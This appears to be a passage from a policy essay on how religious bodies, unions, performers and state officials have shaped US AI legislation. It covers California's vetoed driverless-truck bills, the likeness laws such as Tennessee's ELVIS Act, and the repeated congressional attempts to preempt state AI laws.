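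On 30 October the Pope made two points to AI scientists at the Vatican that legislators could turn directly into law. He said that decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force must remain under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight," according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, and gave target lists and border control databases as examples. He also opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, because people harmed by a system would then have to confront "a faceless entity" instead of the humans responsible. Idaho and Utah already have laws that deny AI legal personhood.

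Neither position would affect how a company trains or tests a frontier model. Leo came closer in another part of the speech, where he asked for shared standards, independent supervision and clear ways to hold people accountable, so that others could examine and challenge decisions about developing AI (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, 2026, the Vatican's Italian text). A bill requiring outside audits of frontier developers would fit that description, but so would many weaker bills. He was more definite about lethal autonomous weapons, and encouraged governments meeting in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning them.

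The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, helped organise the October meeting. Schattschneider would expect such campaigners to look for a larger audience, but the pope had already published his views in May, so the meeting does not prove that the institute shaped them.

In the United States, Catholic organisations have taken these ideas to Congress. The Jesuit Conference of Canada and the United States wrote to congressional leaders on 2 June about what the encyclical meant for AI policy, according to *Jesuits to Congress* (Desciak, 2026). The US Conference of Catholic Bishops had already sent Congress a letter of principles in 2025, summarised in its *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity*. These letters are general, so a legislator could praise them and still vote against any particular bill.

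The bishops went further on 16 September 2026, when more than a dozen of them met members of Congress. They asked for AI guardrails in general terms and for the passage of a specific bill, KOSA (Scanlon, 2026, *In AI guardrails push, US bishops advocate for Kids Online Safety Act*). KOSA does not regulate the development of frontier AI, but asking for it was still a commitment, because it put the bishops on the opposite side from Students for Life Action, normally an ally. The timing was poor, since Congress was about to leave until after the November elections.

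On the same day, the bishops announced an AI task force led by Oscar Cantú, the bishop of San Jose in Silicon Valley. At the conference's November meeting, he promised that it would help lobby for "clear guardrails" and speak up for workers, according to Crux's *US Catholic bishops’ new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (2026). The bishops also changed their investment guidelines to exclude companies whose AI fails to safeguard human dignity. Other Catholic institutions use these guidelines, so the change could put some pressure on companies without any vote in Congress, though "dignity" is a vague test for investors.

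Cantú admitted in a video that bishops didn't know much about technology but were learning quickly. They do know a lot about hospitals, and one of the task force's advisers, the bioethicist Charles Camosy, is mainly concerned with keeping people at the centre of health care. Catholic hospitals treat more than one in seven American patients each day, so a bill on medical AI would affect institutions that the church runs, and the bishops might bargain over its details as well as its principles.

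Southern Baptists have so far mostly made general statements about AI. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution on AI in June 2023. Its public policy arm, the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC, 2024), cited the resolution in a letter to House members and asked them to develop policies that respect human dignity. Baptists in Alabama adopted their own resolution in November 2026, according to The Alabama Baptist's *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions* (2026). Such resolutions express the view of the delegates who vote on them and do not bind individual churches. A legislator can learn from them that AI worries Baptist voters, but not how those voters would react to a particular clause.

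In 2025 the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), which represents dozens of denominations, urged Congress to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to its *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence*. Other faith leaders signed a letter against a similar proposal that November. Opposing these proposals did not amount to supporting new duties on AI companies, and an organisation can defend a state's right to regulate AI without having a view on how much computation should bring a model under the law.

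Other evangelical leaders have been friendlier to the industry's position. According to Fox News, a group of them wrote to Trump in 2025, calling him the "AI President" and saying that "Divine Providence" had put him in office to guide the world on AI. They also asked him to make sure that companies developed it responsibly. Since Trump has largely rejected calls to slow AI down, evangelicals who trust him may be reluctant to back a bill he opposes.

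*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the broadest religious and secular support of these statements. The Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association endorsed it alongside the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Progressive Democrats of America. It is a set of principles for keeping humans in charge of AI, so endorsers did not have to agree on a regulator, a penalty or a definition of frontier AI. No major American church body appears to have endorsed a bill that would regulate frontier developers. Until one does, a sponsor can't know whether churches would still support a bill after seeing its details. FOSTA nearly lost the support of anti-trafficking groups over its details in 2017.

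## Unions and laws that keep a human in the job

Religious bodies have mostly asked for principles to govern AI, while unions are more likely to ask for a specific clause, often one that keeps a person in a job a machine could do. In California, the Teamsters want a trained person aboard every heavy driverless truck. Legislators passed that requirement twice by huge margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it both times. Ten days before the second veto, he signed two laws, backed by the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, on digital copies of performers.

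### Two truck bills and two vetoes

Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, a Democrat, and Tom Lackey, a Republican and retired highway patrol officer, introduced Assembly Bill 316 in January 2023. It would have banned driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds from public roads unless they carried a "human safety operator" trained to operate the vehicle and shut it off. It would have covered large delivery vans as well as the biggest trucks. The Assembly passed the bill 69 to 4 and the Senate passed it 36 to 2, according to Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 22 September 2023.

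Cecilia Aguiar-Curry returned with a nearly identical bill, AB 2286. The Assembly first passed it 63 to 4, according to her office's *Majority Leader Aguiar-Curry Bill To Protect Traveling Public, Trucking Jobs Passes Assembly* (2024). In August 2024 the Senate passed it 31 to 3 and the Assembly approved the final text 70 to 1, according to the legislation tracker Plural. Newsom vetoed it on 27 September.

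The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had barred driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds since 2018, even for testing, so neither bill would have taken any trucks off the road. The bills would have put the requirement for a human into statute, so that the DMV couldn't drop it by changing its own rules. To remove it, truck companies would have had to get a bill through both chambers and past the governor, rather than only persuade the DMV, whose director the governor appoints.

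Both bills had enough votes to override a veto, which in California takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. But the state's legislators haven't overridden a governor in more than forty years, and nobody seriously expected them to do it for these bills. Before the veto, one of Newsom's top business officials had publicly opposed AB 316, the news site StateScoop reported. A Democrat who expects a veto can please the Teamsters by voting yes and never have to answer for the law. The margins are therefore weak evidence of how many legislators would have fought for the bills.

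In his 2023 veto message, Newsom argued that the DMV already had the power it needed. The agency consulted the highway patrol and federal regulators, and could suspend a company's permit. He also told the state's labour agency to lead talks on the jobs that driverless trucks might eliminate, according to Truckers News' *CA governor vetos bill requiring drivers in autonomous trucks*. A year later, the DMV had draft rules. Newsom added in his *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024) that 35 jurisdictions had authorised testing of heavy driverless vehicles and that California was the only state actively prohibiting them. He complained that the bill's backers had turned down several rounds of amendments, but didn't describe the amendments, so it is hard to tell which side was being unreasonable.

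A crash tested the 2023 argument within ten days. On 2 October a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing its video before the dragging began, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Newsom could say that the regulator had acted, but the Teamsters could reply that it did so only after somebody was hurt and had depended on the company for an honest account.

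### What the two sides knew about safety

Opponents of AB 316 pointed out that driverless trucks already ran in Arizona, Texas and Arkansas without a fatal crash. Jeff Farrah, who heads the industry's trade association, said that 4,400 people had died on California's roads the year before, overwhelmingly through human error, according to Transport Topics' *Driverless Trucks Face Regulatory Opposition in California*.

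The clean record is weak evidence of safety, because fatal crashes are rare. Large trucks in the United States are involved in fewer than two fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, an ordinary truck has about a 98 percent chance of covering a million miles without one. A truck ten times as dangerous would still have about an 84 percent chance. The share of crashes that people cause also does not show how many a computer would cause in their place.

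Supporters had little evidence about trucks either. They argued that a loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds and that somebody needs to take charge when the system fails. Their best evidence came later, from cars. On 20 December 2025 a blackout in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and robotaxis run by Waymo, Google's sister company, stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. A trained person in the cab could have driven a stalled vehicle away, and a stalled truck on a freeway is a worse obstacle than a stalled car.

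It is less clear that a human operator would prevent a sudden crash. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona while its safety operator was looking at a phone. People who monitor a machine that nearly always works tend to stop watching. The operator is probably most useful after something has gone wrong.

National crash figures don't settle the matter because nearly all of the driving behind them was by cars, many of them in city traffic. Companies have reported two deaths and 218 injury crashes since 2021, only seven of them serious, according to the committee's paper.

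### The DMV opens the roads

In 2025 Aguiar-Curry tried a different approach with AB 33, which would have barred driverless vehicles from delivering goods to homes or businesses without a human operator, with fines of up to $25,000 for each violation. The Assembly passed it 57 to 7, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 33* (2025). On 9 September 2025 Senator Lena Gonzalez, who had voted for the bill in committee, had it moved to the inactive file, the last action listed in LegiScan's *CA AB33*. Its backers had little reason to send Newsom a third bill after he had vetoed two.

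The DMV adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026. A company must drive a heavy truck 500,000 miles with a safety driver, then another 500,000 without one, before it can apply to run the truck commercially. At least 100,000 miles of each stage must be in California. The rules still exclude hazardous loads, bulk liquids and oversized loads. The draft that Newsom described in his 2024 veto message confined heavy trucks to roads with speed limits of 50 miles an hour or more. The final rules are looser on this point. They keep heavy trucks off only the slowest local roads, and let them use even those on a direct route to a depot or warehouse.

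By August, Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies with permission to test autonomous trucks, as Lockridge (2026) reported in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*. On 5 August, Teamsters California sued the DMV to have the rules repealed. According to the Teamsters (2026), the department avoided a full economic study by using a shortcut meant for minor changes, and it claimed that heavy driverless vehicles wouldn't eliminate any jobs. In its complaint, quoted by the Missoula Current, the union said more than 200,000 jobs were eventually at risk.

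Both numbers are probably wrong for the next few years. Trucks that must first cover a million test miles won't replace many drivers in the first year, but a company that expects to replace no drivers has no reason to spend money on the technology.

The union may not need to win in court. The Teamsters say Xavier Becerra, whom Californians elected governor in November, promised during the campaign to reverse the rules on heavy trucks. He made few other policy commitments, according to LAist's *Xavier Becerra is California's next governor* (2026), so this one will be easy to hold him to. He takes office on 4 January. The DMV could be slow to reverse the rules, since it took twenty months to get from its first draft to the final text. A third bill from the legislature might be quicker, and this time the governor would have promised to support its aim.

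Congress could still override state rules on driverless trucks. In July 2025 Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican, introduced a bill to set national rules for them. In August 2026 states were still writing their own rules because there were no federal ones, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (2026). The Teamsters also opposed the broader attempts in Congress to override state AI laws.

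### Is "safety" another word for jobs?

In *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026), Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, accused the Teamsters of using safety language to conceal a labour argument. He conceded that the union might be right about the missing study, but noted that its lawsuit asks the court to throw out the rules, not to order the study. He also pointed out that the early Teamsters drove horses and, when motor vehicles arrived, retrained and recruited the new drivers.

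The history is less damaging than Dalton thinks. Motor trucks replaced horses but still needed drivers, so the early Teamsters could organise the drivers. A driverless truck has no driver for the union to recruit.

His main charge has better support in the bills. AB 33's restriction depended on what a vehicle carried. A driverless car that could lawfully take a passenger across San Francisco couldn't have delivered a parcel along the same streets. Both trips pose the same danger to other road users, but only the delivery threatens a delivery driver's job. AB 2286 would have required a report on employment as well as public safety to help legislators decide whether to keep the human operator. They could therefore have kept the operator to protect jobs, even if the trucks had proved safe.

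The bills' backers discussed jobs openly. AB 33's findings included drivers' livelihoods alongside road safety. When Aguiar-Curry reintroduced the truck bill in 2024, she wanted legislators to decide when driverless trucks were safe and when there was "a REAL plan for our trucking workers," according to the Teamsters (2024). She was less candid in a hearing on AB 33, telling a committee that the issue was "all about public safety," according to CalMatters' transcript.

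The unions can also reply that a motive doesn't make a safety claim false. Truck companies say driverless trucks will save lives, but the companies would also no longer have to pay drivers. Anyone who discounts the Teamsters' warnings because of self-interest should discount the companies' assurances too. And a legislature may protect livelihoods for their own sake, provided it admits it is doing so.

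It is more useful to ask what each provision would do.

| Provision | Effect on accidents | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| A trained person aboard (AB 316, AB 2286) | Some: the person can move a stalled truck and help police, but may miss a sudden danger | Keeps a post in every truck |
| Crash reports within ten days, and yearly reports of each time the self-driving system was switched off (AB 2286) | Indirect: regulators can find faults sooner | None |
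| No deliveries by vehicles without a human operator (AB 33) | Little, since similar cars may carry passengers | Protects delivery drivers |
| Emergency phone line, remote shut-off and temporary no-go zones (AB 1777) | Some: stalled vehicles clear the road faster | Creates a few remote posts |
| A million test miles (DMV rules) | Would expose common faults, but not rare fatal ones | Temporary work for test drivers |

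Newsom signed AB 1777 in 2024, the same year he vetoed AB 2286. Complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials about robotaxis blocking streets had prompted the bill. The DMV's 2026 rules put it into effect and require staff to answer the emergency line within 30 seconds. They also require crash reports from every company, and replace reports on switching off the self-driving system with figures on system failures, stalled vehicles and hard braking. California has therefore adopted most of the safety measures in the table that don't require a person in the vehicle.

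Some of these measures are weak. Police can now issue a notice when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic law, but the notice carries no set penalty. Remote staff may work from other countries, because the DMV accepts foreign driving licences, so a company could keep a human involved in every journey without employing any Californians. That might satisfy people who care only about safety, if the staff are well trained and the connection is reliable, but it would not satisfy the Teamsters, who also want to protect jobs.

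The truck bills failed even though the Teamsters had both the public reason and the private interest that Yandle thought a lasting rule needed. The companies that employ drivers opposed the bills. Chris Spear, president of the American Trucking Associations, welcomed the first veto, according to Transport Topics' *California Passes Similar AV Legislation Vetoed Last Year*. More than 50 organisations opposed the second bill, including disability advocates, who may have feared a precedent for restricting driverless cars that could help people who can't drive.

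### Software that disciplines and fires

Unions had the same trouble with a bill that covered far more workplaces. Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, wrote Senate Bill 7 in 2025, and California's labour federation sponsored it. The bill would have required employers to tell workers when they used automated systems to make decisions about them. It would also have barred employers from relying on such a system alone to discipline or dismiss someone, and required a person to review the decision.

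Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. He objected that the duty to notify workers covered even harmless tools, and thought the state should first see how well its privacy agency's new rules on automated decisions worked.

SB 7 would have prevented few accidents and saved almost no jobs. A human reviewer might notice that a warehouse worker had been fired for missing an unsafe target, which could make the target easier to resist. But the employer could still dismiss anyone once a manager had looked at the file. The bill was mainly about fairness, and it placed duties on nearly every employer that used software for such decisions, so the unions had no industry as an ally.

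### What performers won

Performers have had more success with laws about imitation. The record companies' trade body and SAG-AFTRA both supported Tennessee's ELVIS Act, short for Ensuring Likeness Voice and Image Security. It passed both chambers in 2024 without a vote against it, and Republican Governor Bill Lee signed it that March. Its backers had announced it in January at RCA Records, where House majority leader William Lamberth spoke, according to a caption in Pluribus News' *Outside groups prep AI regulation push amid tech, Trump opposition*.

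The ELVIS Act required little change to Tennessee law. Since 1984 the state has treated a person's name, photograph and likeness as property that heirs can inherit. The 1984 law followed years of litigation over who could sell Elvis Presley's image after his death. The ELVIS Act added protection for the voice. A singer can now sue someone who publishes an imitation of their voice without permission, or who distributes software made mainly to produce such imitations. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on the singer's behalf.

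California's two laws are just as narrow. AB 2602 makes a contract clause on digital replicas unenforceable if the replica would do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, the clause doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer in the deal. A studio can comply by describing the uses more specifically. The union exception also gives performers a reason to work under a SAG-AFTRA contract, which is the kind of private benefit Yandle describes. AB 1836 requires anyone who uses a digital replica of a dead performer in a film or recording to get the estate's consent first, with exceptions for uses such as news and satire.

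The narrow scope helped because few businesses had to change what they did. It also helped that legislators could extend an existing property right and let its owner sue, without creating a regulator or deciding how safe a technology was. In Tennessee, the established record industry wanted the same thing as the workers because it loses money when anyone can imitate its singers. Trucking companies, by contrast, save money when they don't need drivers.

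An allied industry may matter least of the three. California's studios stood to gain from replicas, but AB 2602 became law anyway. SAG-AFTRA had already won consent and payment for replicas in the contract that ended its 118-day strike in 2023, so the studios had accepted the main idea before legislators voted. The union had less success with bills outside its own trade. It supported SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI, but Newsom vetoed it twelve days after signing the replica laws.

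These laws were easy to pass because they are narrow, but they protect only a performer's voice and face, not the performer's job. A studio that wants an extra for a crowd scene can generate a person who resembles nobody in particular, without needing anyone's consent.

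## Defeating the federal ban on state AI laws: agreement on a no

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, which could have suspended Tennessee's ELVIS Act and many other laws. The ban would have kept states from enforcing their technology safety laws while putting no duty on companies. Unions, civil rights groups, Republican governors, pastors and right-wing podcasters all opposed it. They helped keep it out of two bills in 2025 and were fighting a third version in 2026, though they have never agreed on what an AI law should contain.

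### A short clause in a long bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute proposed the pause in 2024. Supporters argued that companies would otherwise have to follow fifty sets of state rules while Congress worked out national ones. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, suggested the idea at a hearing in May 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him it was hard to imagine complying with fifty different sets of rules.

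House Republicans then added a ten-year ban to the tax and spending bill that Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. Fortune (2025) reported that the brief clause surprised people who follow the industry and outraged state governments. The House passed the bill later that month. On 3 June Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted that she hadn't known the ban was in the 940-page text. She said she would have voted no, and would do so when the bill came back if the ban was still in it. Schattschneider thought the winning side should keep a conflict small, and hiding a clause in a bill about something else does that, but it also gave members like Greene a grievance.

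The Senate was handling the bill under reconciliation, which lets budget bills pass by a simple majority without the usual 60 votes to end debate. Every provision in such a bill must directly affect the budget, which a plain ban on state laws doesn't, so Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. He first proposed to cut off states that regulated AI from a $42 billion broadband programme, and later only from a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). On 21 June the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that the provision could stay, CFO Dive reported.

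Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the new version's wording still let the commerce secretary put the whole $42 billion at risk. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that states would have to choose between protecting residents and connecting them to the internet. Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser who hosts the *War Room* podcast, made the same objection on behalf of Republican states with many rural voters.

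Reconciliation also lets senators force votes on as many amendments as they like. Republicans held 53 seats and a tied amendment fails, so even with all 47 Democrats, an amendment to remove the ban needed four Republican votes. In late June The Texas Tribune named Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as the ban's most ardent Republican opponents. Cruz could save the ban by winning back one of them.

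### The exemption that lost Blackburn

Cruz chose to negotiate with Blackburn, who wanted to protect Nashville's music business, which had backed the ELVIS Act, and KOSA, which she sponsors. On Sunday 29 June they announced a deal that cut the ban to five years and exempted several kinds of state law, including those on children's online safety and on a person's name, image and voice.

The exemption had a condition that laws address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden," according to the text quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. Those words end a long list, just after a mention of common law, the law judges make through their decisions. If the condition applied only to common law, the ELVIS Act was safe, but if it applied to the whole list, the act was at risk, because nearly all of the burden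 of a law against imitating voices with AI falls on AI companies.

The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, thought the position of a comma made the second reading more likely, and concluded that the deal would probably not protect the laws Blackburn wanted to protect. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* was more favourable, arguing that the deal simply added examples to a broad exemption for ordinary laws. Only a court could have settled the question, and the uncertainty favoured the companies, which could challenge almost any state law in the meantime.

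Opponents who do not usually appear together attacked the same words on the same day. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, called the new version "dangerously worse than the original" because it also put common law at risk. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to the White House, privately told Bannon that the deal was worse than the original and that they had to kill it. The same phrase drew objections from the ACLU, songwriters and dockworkers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, the Democrats' collection of objections, includes Bannon and Davis but not Davis's private remark.

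Cruz had negotiated with Blackburn as if she could speak for the groups whose causes she supported, but she could deliver only her own vote. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, complained that the deal "was developed without our input." An organised coalition might have sent a negotiator, but these groups had none.

On Monday evening Blackburn withdrew that as well. In a statement, she called the wording "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most," and an hour later she and Cantwell filed an amendment to remove the whole ban. Bannon and Davis claim much of the credit. In *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, written for The Verge, Nguyen describes how they spent Monday urging listeners to call the Senate, and how Bannon promised Blackburn his audience's support if she backed out. Davis counted 9,000 contacts with senators, about 90 for each.

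Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. He announced her decision two hours before she did, but that proves only that they were talking. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, who had no obvious reason to credit others, thought Bannon and Davis's account was basically right. But the legal criticism was public by Monday, concerned the two causes she cared about most, and matches the reason she gave. The wording probably gave her the reason to leave, and Bannon made it safer for a Republican about to defy her own leadership.

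### What 99 to 1 measured

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, according to the Senate Daily Press Gallery (2025). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against removing it. Opponents of preempting state laws have quoted the figure ever since, but it greatly overstates how many senators were against the ban.

Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, was delighted by the result but admitted that hours earlier the ban had looked as if it might survive. According to *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025), Cruz thought his compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. By Monday night the opponents probably had 52 votes: the 47 Democrats, the four Republicans whom the Tribune had named, and Susan Collins of Maine, who signed on to Blackburn's amendment that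 evening. The other 47 votes to remove the ban came from Republicans who had given little sign of opposing it, including Cruz.

Those 47 had several reasons to vote yes. Trump had reportedly backed the compromise over the weekend, and some supporters expected him to give Republicans political cover with a public statement at 1 a.m., but he never made one. Davis had been texting the White House to keep the president neutral. Once the ban was going to lose anyway, a senator who voted to keep it would have gained nothing and risked an attack ad. Cruz conceded that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter," as quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*.

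Cruz had also withdrawn the compromise, so a senator who liked a five-year pause with exemptions could vote only on the ten-year version. Greene's threat had put the whole tax bill in danger in the House, which gave some Republicans a reason to remove the ban that had little to do with AI. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had organised Republican governors against the ban, called its removal a win for Trump's bill, but most of the Democrats who voted for removal wanted that bill to fail.

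Supporters of the ban evidently didn't believe that 99 senators opposed it, because they brought it back within five months.

### Twenty reasons to say no

Before the vote, Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee published two lists of opponents, *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* and *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, with a quotation from each group. The Democrats chose the entries to look varied, so the lists are a good guide to what each group thought would persuade a senator but not to how strongly it felt.

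| Kind of reason | Who gave it | What they feared losing |
|---|---|---|
| States' rights | 17 Republican governors, 40 attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers, the National Conference of State Legislatures, the Heritage Foundation | Laws that both parties had passed, and the power to pass more |
| Jobs | Teamsters | Protection for workers, in exchange for special treatment of a few companies |
| Children and sexual abuse | Institute for Family Studies, Encode, the Heritage Foundation | State laws against pornographic deepfakes, and limits on large technology companies |
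| Civil rights | Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Center for Democracy & Technology, Data & Society | Remedies when software wrongly denies someone health care, housing or a job |
| Lawsuits and consumer protection | American Association for Justice, Consumer Federation of America, Public Citizen | The right to sue over fraud, injury or a death |
| The speed of AI | Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic | Any ability to respond, if AI changes the world within two years |

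Some of these opponents had money or power at stake as well as a principle. The American Association for Justice represents trial lawyers, who earn their living from the lawsuits the association wanted to protect. Governors and legislators were defending their own authority. So the mixture of public and private motives that Yandle described can also help stop a rule.

Catastrophic risk is almost missing from the lists. Encode, a youth-led group that had campaigned for California's SB 1047 on frontier AI, talked about deepfake pornography and scams aimed at old people. Amodei came closest when he wrote about how fast AI was moving, but he didn't mention any disaster. Campaigners did use the argument elsewhere. The Alliance for Secure AI, which favours a cautious approach to the technology, planned advertisements on Fox News streaming and Newsmax to remind conservatives what their own politicians,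 including Cruz, had once said about AI "going rogue." When addressing senators, though, groups worried about the distant future mostly talked about harms that had already happened.

Sexual deepfakes were the closest the ban's opponents came to a shared complaint. The Institute for Family Studies, a research group that promotes marriage, raised them, as did Data & Society, Encode and the Leadership Conference. But Congress had already passed the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to share such images without consent and requires platforms to remove them. Cruz, the ban's chief supporter, had steered it through the Senate. Since he shared the concern, it is unlikely to be what united the ban's opponents.

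The groups opposing the ban were often defending laws that their allies disliked. The Leadership Conference wanted states to be able to punish discrimination by software, as Colorado had decided to do. Cruz denounced left-wing groups for wanting to use such rules "to mandate woke AI," and many conservatives who opposed the ban would have agreed with him about the rules. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas who wrote to Cruz against the ban, wants her state to regulate lightly except where children are concerned. Keeping the power with the states suited all of them because Colorado and Texas could have different laws. They didn't have to agree on what the right law was, a question any national bill would have raised.

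### The defence bill

Supporters next tried the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. In a post on 18 November 2025, Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of state rules and asked Congress to add it to the bill.

The opposition reassembled quickly. Attorneys general of both parties objected, and JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reported that more than 270 state lawmakers did too. The AFL-CIO (2025) wrote to every House member on behalf of nearly 15 million workers. It reminded them of the 99 to 1 vote and listed issues it wanted AI laws to cover, such as privacy, training and workers' rights.

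Forty-three faith leaders sent a separate letter. MacKenzie's *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption* lists signers from the conservative Christian legal group Liberty Counsel, the Jewish Earth Alliance, the National Association of Evangelicals and Mormon Women for Ethical Government. They warned that a ban would shut "communities of faith and conscience" out of decisions about schools, courts and hospitals. Such different believers could sign the letter because their complaint was about who gets to decide. MacKenzie also cites a poll by the Institute for Family Studies in which Americans opposed such a ban by three to one. The institute had publicly opposed the first ban, so the exact ratio deserves some caution.

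Some religious opponents have a deeper objection to AI. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, called the attempt to build something greater than the human mind one of "the most blasphemous endeavors" a person could undertake. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thinks concern about "man's place in the cosmos" is the central issue on the right, according to Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. That concern is a reason to stop building certain systems altogether, while a civil rights group that wants a fairer hiring algorithm is asking for a better product.

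The defence bill text that Congress released on 7 December left out the ban, even though Trump had now backed it in public. In that respect the defeat was more impressive than July's. But the defence bill, unlike the tax bill, needed 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats had enough votes to block it alone. The conservatives who objected may therefore have made it easier to drop the ban without being necessary to its defeat.

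### The president's order

Four days later Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which needed no vote. He told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the commerce secretary to identify "onerous" state laws and to deny part of the remaining broadband money to states that have them, as far as federal law allows. This revived Cruz's threat from June, which had needed the support of 51 senators.

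Before Trump signed the order, Bannon's show had tried to repeat its July campaign to stop it, The Verge reported. The show had much less leverage this time because the decision was Trump's alone and he had already said what he wanted, whereas in July its callers could press a hundred senators, any of whom could vote against the ban in public. However, the order can't cancel a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade judges, and only Congress could impose a general ban.

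Trump also told his advisers to draft such a law for Congress, with exemptions for child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI. He promised none for laws on jobs or discrimination, and he singled out Colorado's discrimination law as one that might force AI models to give false answers. The offer was well designed to divide the opponents, because it answered the conservatives' most emotional argument but gave unions and civil rights groups nothing. Advocates for children still had reason to be wary, since the Blackburn deal had also included an exemption for them.

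### A freeze with something in return

The third attempt in Congress made more concessions to its opponents, including a shorter and narrower ban. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

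The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the bill still met opposition from industry, civil society and labour. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states asked Congress to reject the freeze, according to the Office of State Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the effort with Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, published the letter and the names of its signers. They include Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's 3D printer bill, and Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own AI bill the White House had opposed by letter.

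The lawmakers objected that the draft would override state laws without a federal framework to replace them. This was unfair for frontier AI, where the draft did include a framework, but accurate for most of their other examples, such as copyright, privacy and discrimination against workers or home buyers. The range of states is more impressive than the number of signers, who were 203 of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators. Of the signers, 28 come from Vermont and none from Texas or Florida.

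More than 130 organisations followed on 18 June with a letter coordinated by Demand Progress, a left-leaning campaign group. Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* reproduces the letter and lists its signers, which range from the Service Employees International Union to the Songwriters Guild of America, the Center for Biological Diversity and Baltimore Clayworks, a pottery centre. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation and Shared Hope International, both supporters of FOSTA-SESTA, also signed. The count is approximate because the list includes both chambers of Minnesota's legislature, presumably after individual members filled in a form. The signers are less mixed than the 2025 opposition, with the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and the Teamsters absent. Those groups may have objected separately or not been asked, but the organised part of the coalition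 had moved left.

The letter's main argument concerns the line between developing an AI model and deploying it. Obernolte and Trahan would leave states free to regulate deployment, meaning how companies put a model to use. The signers replied in three steps:

1. The only way to stop a model from explaining how to build a bioweapon is to train it not to, and training is part of development.
2. A company could therefore describe almost any rule about a model's behaviour as a rule about development, and claim that federal law overrides it.
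3. A state attorney general with a small budget may drop a case when faced with years of litigation, even one the state would have won.

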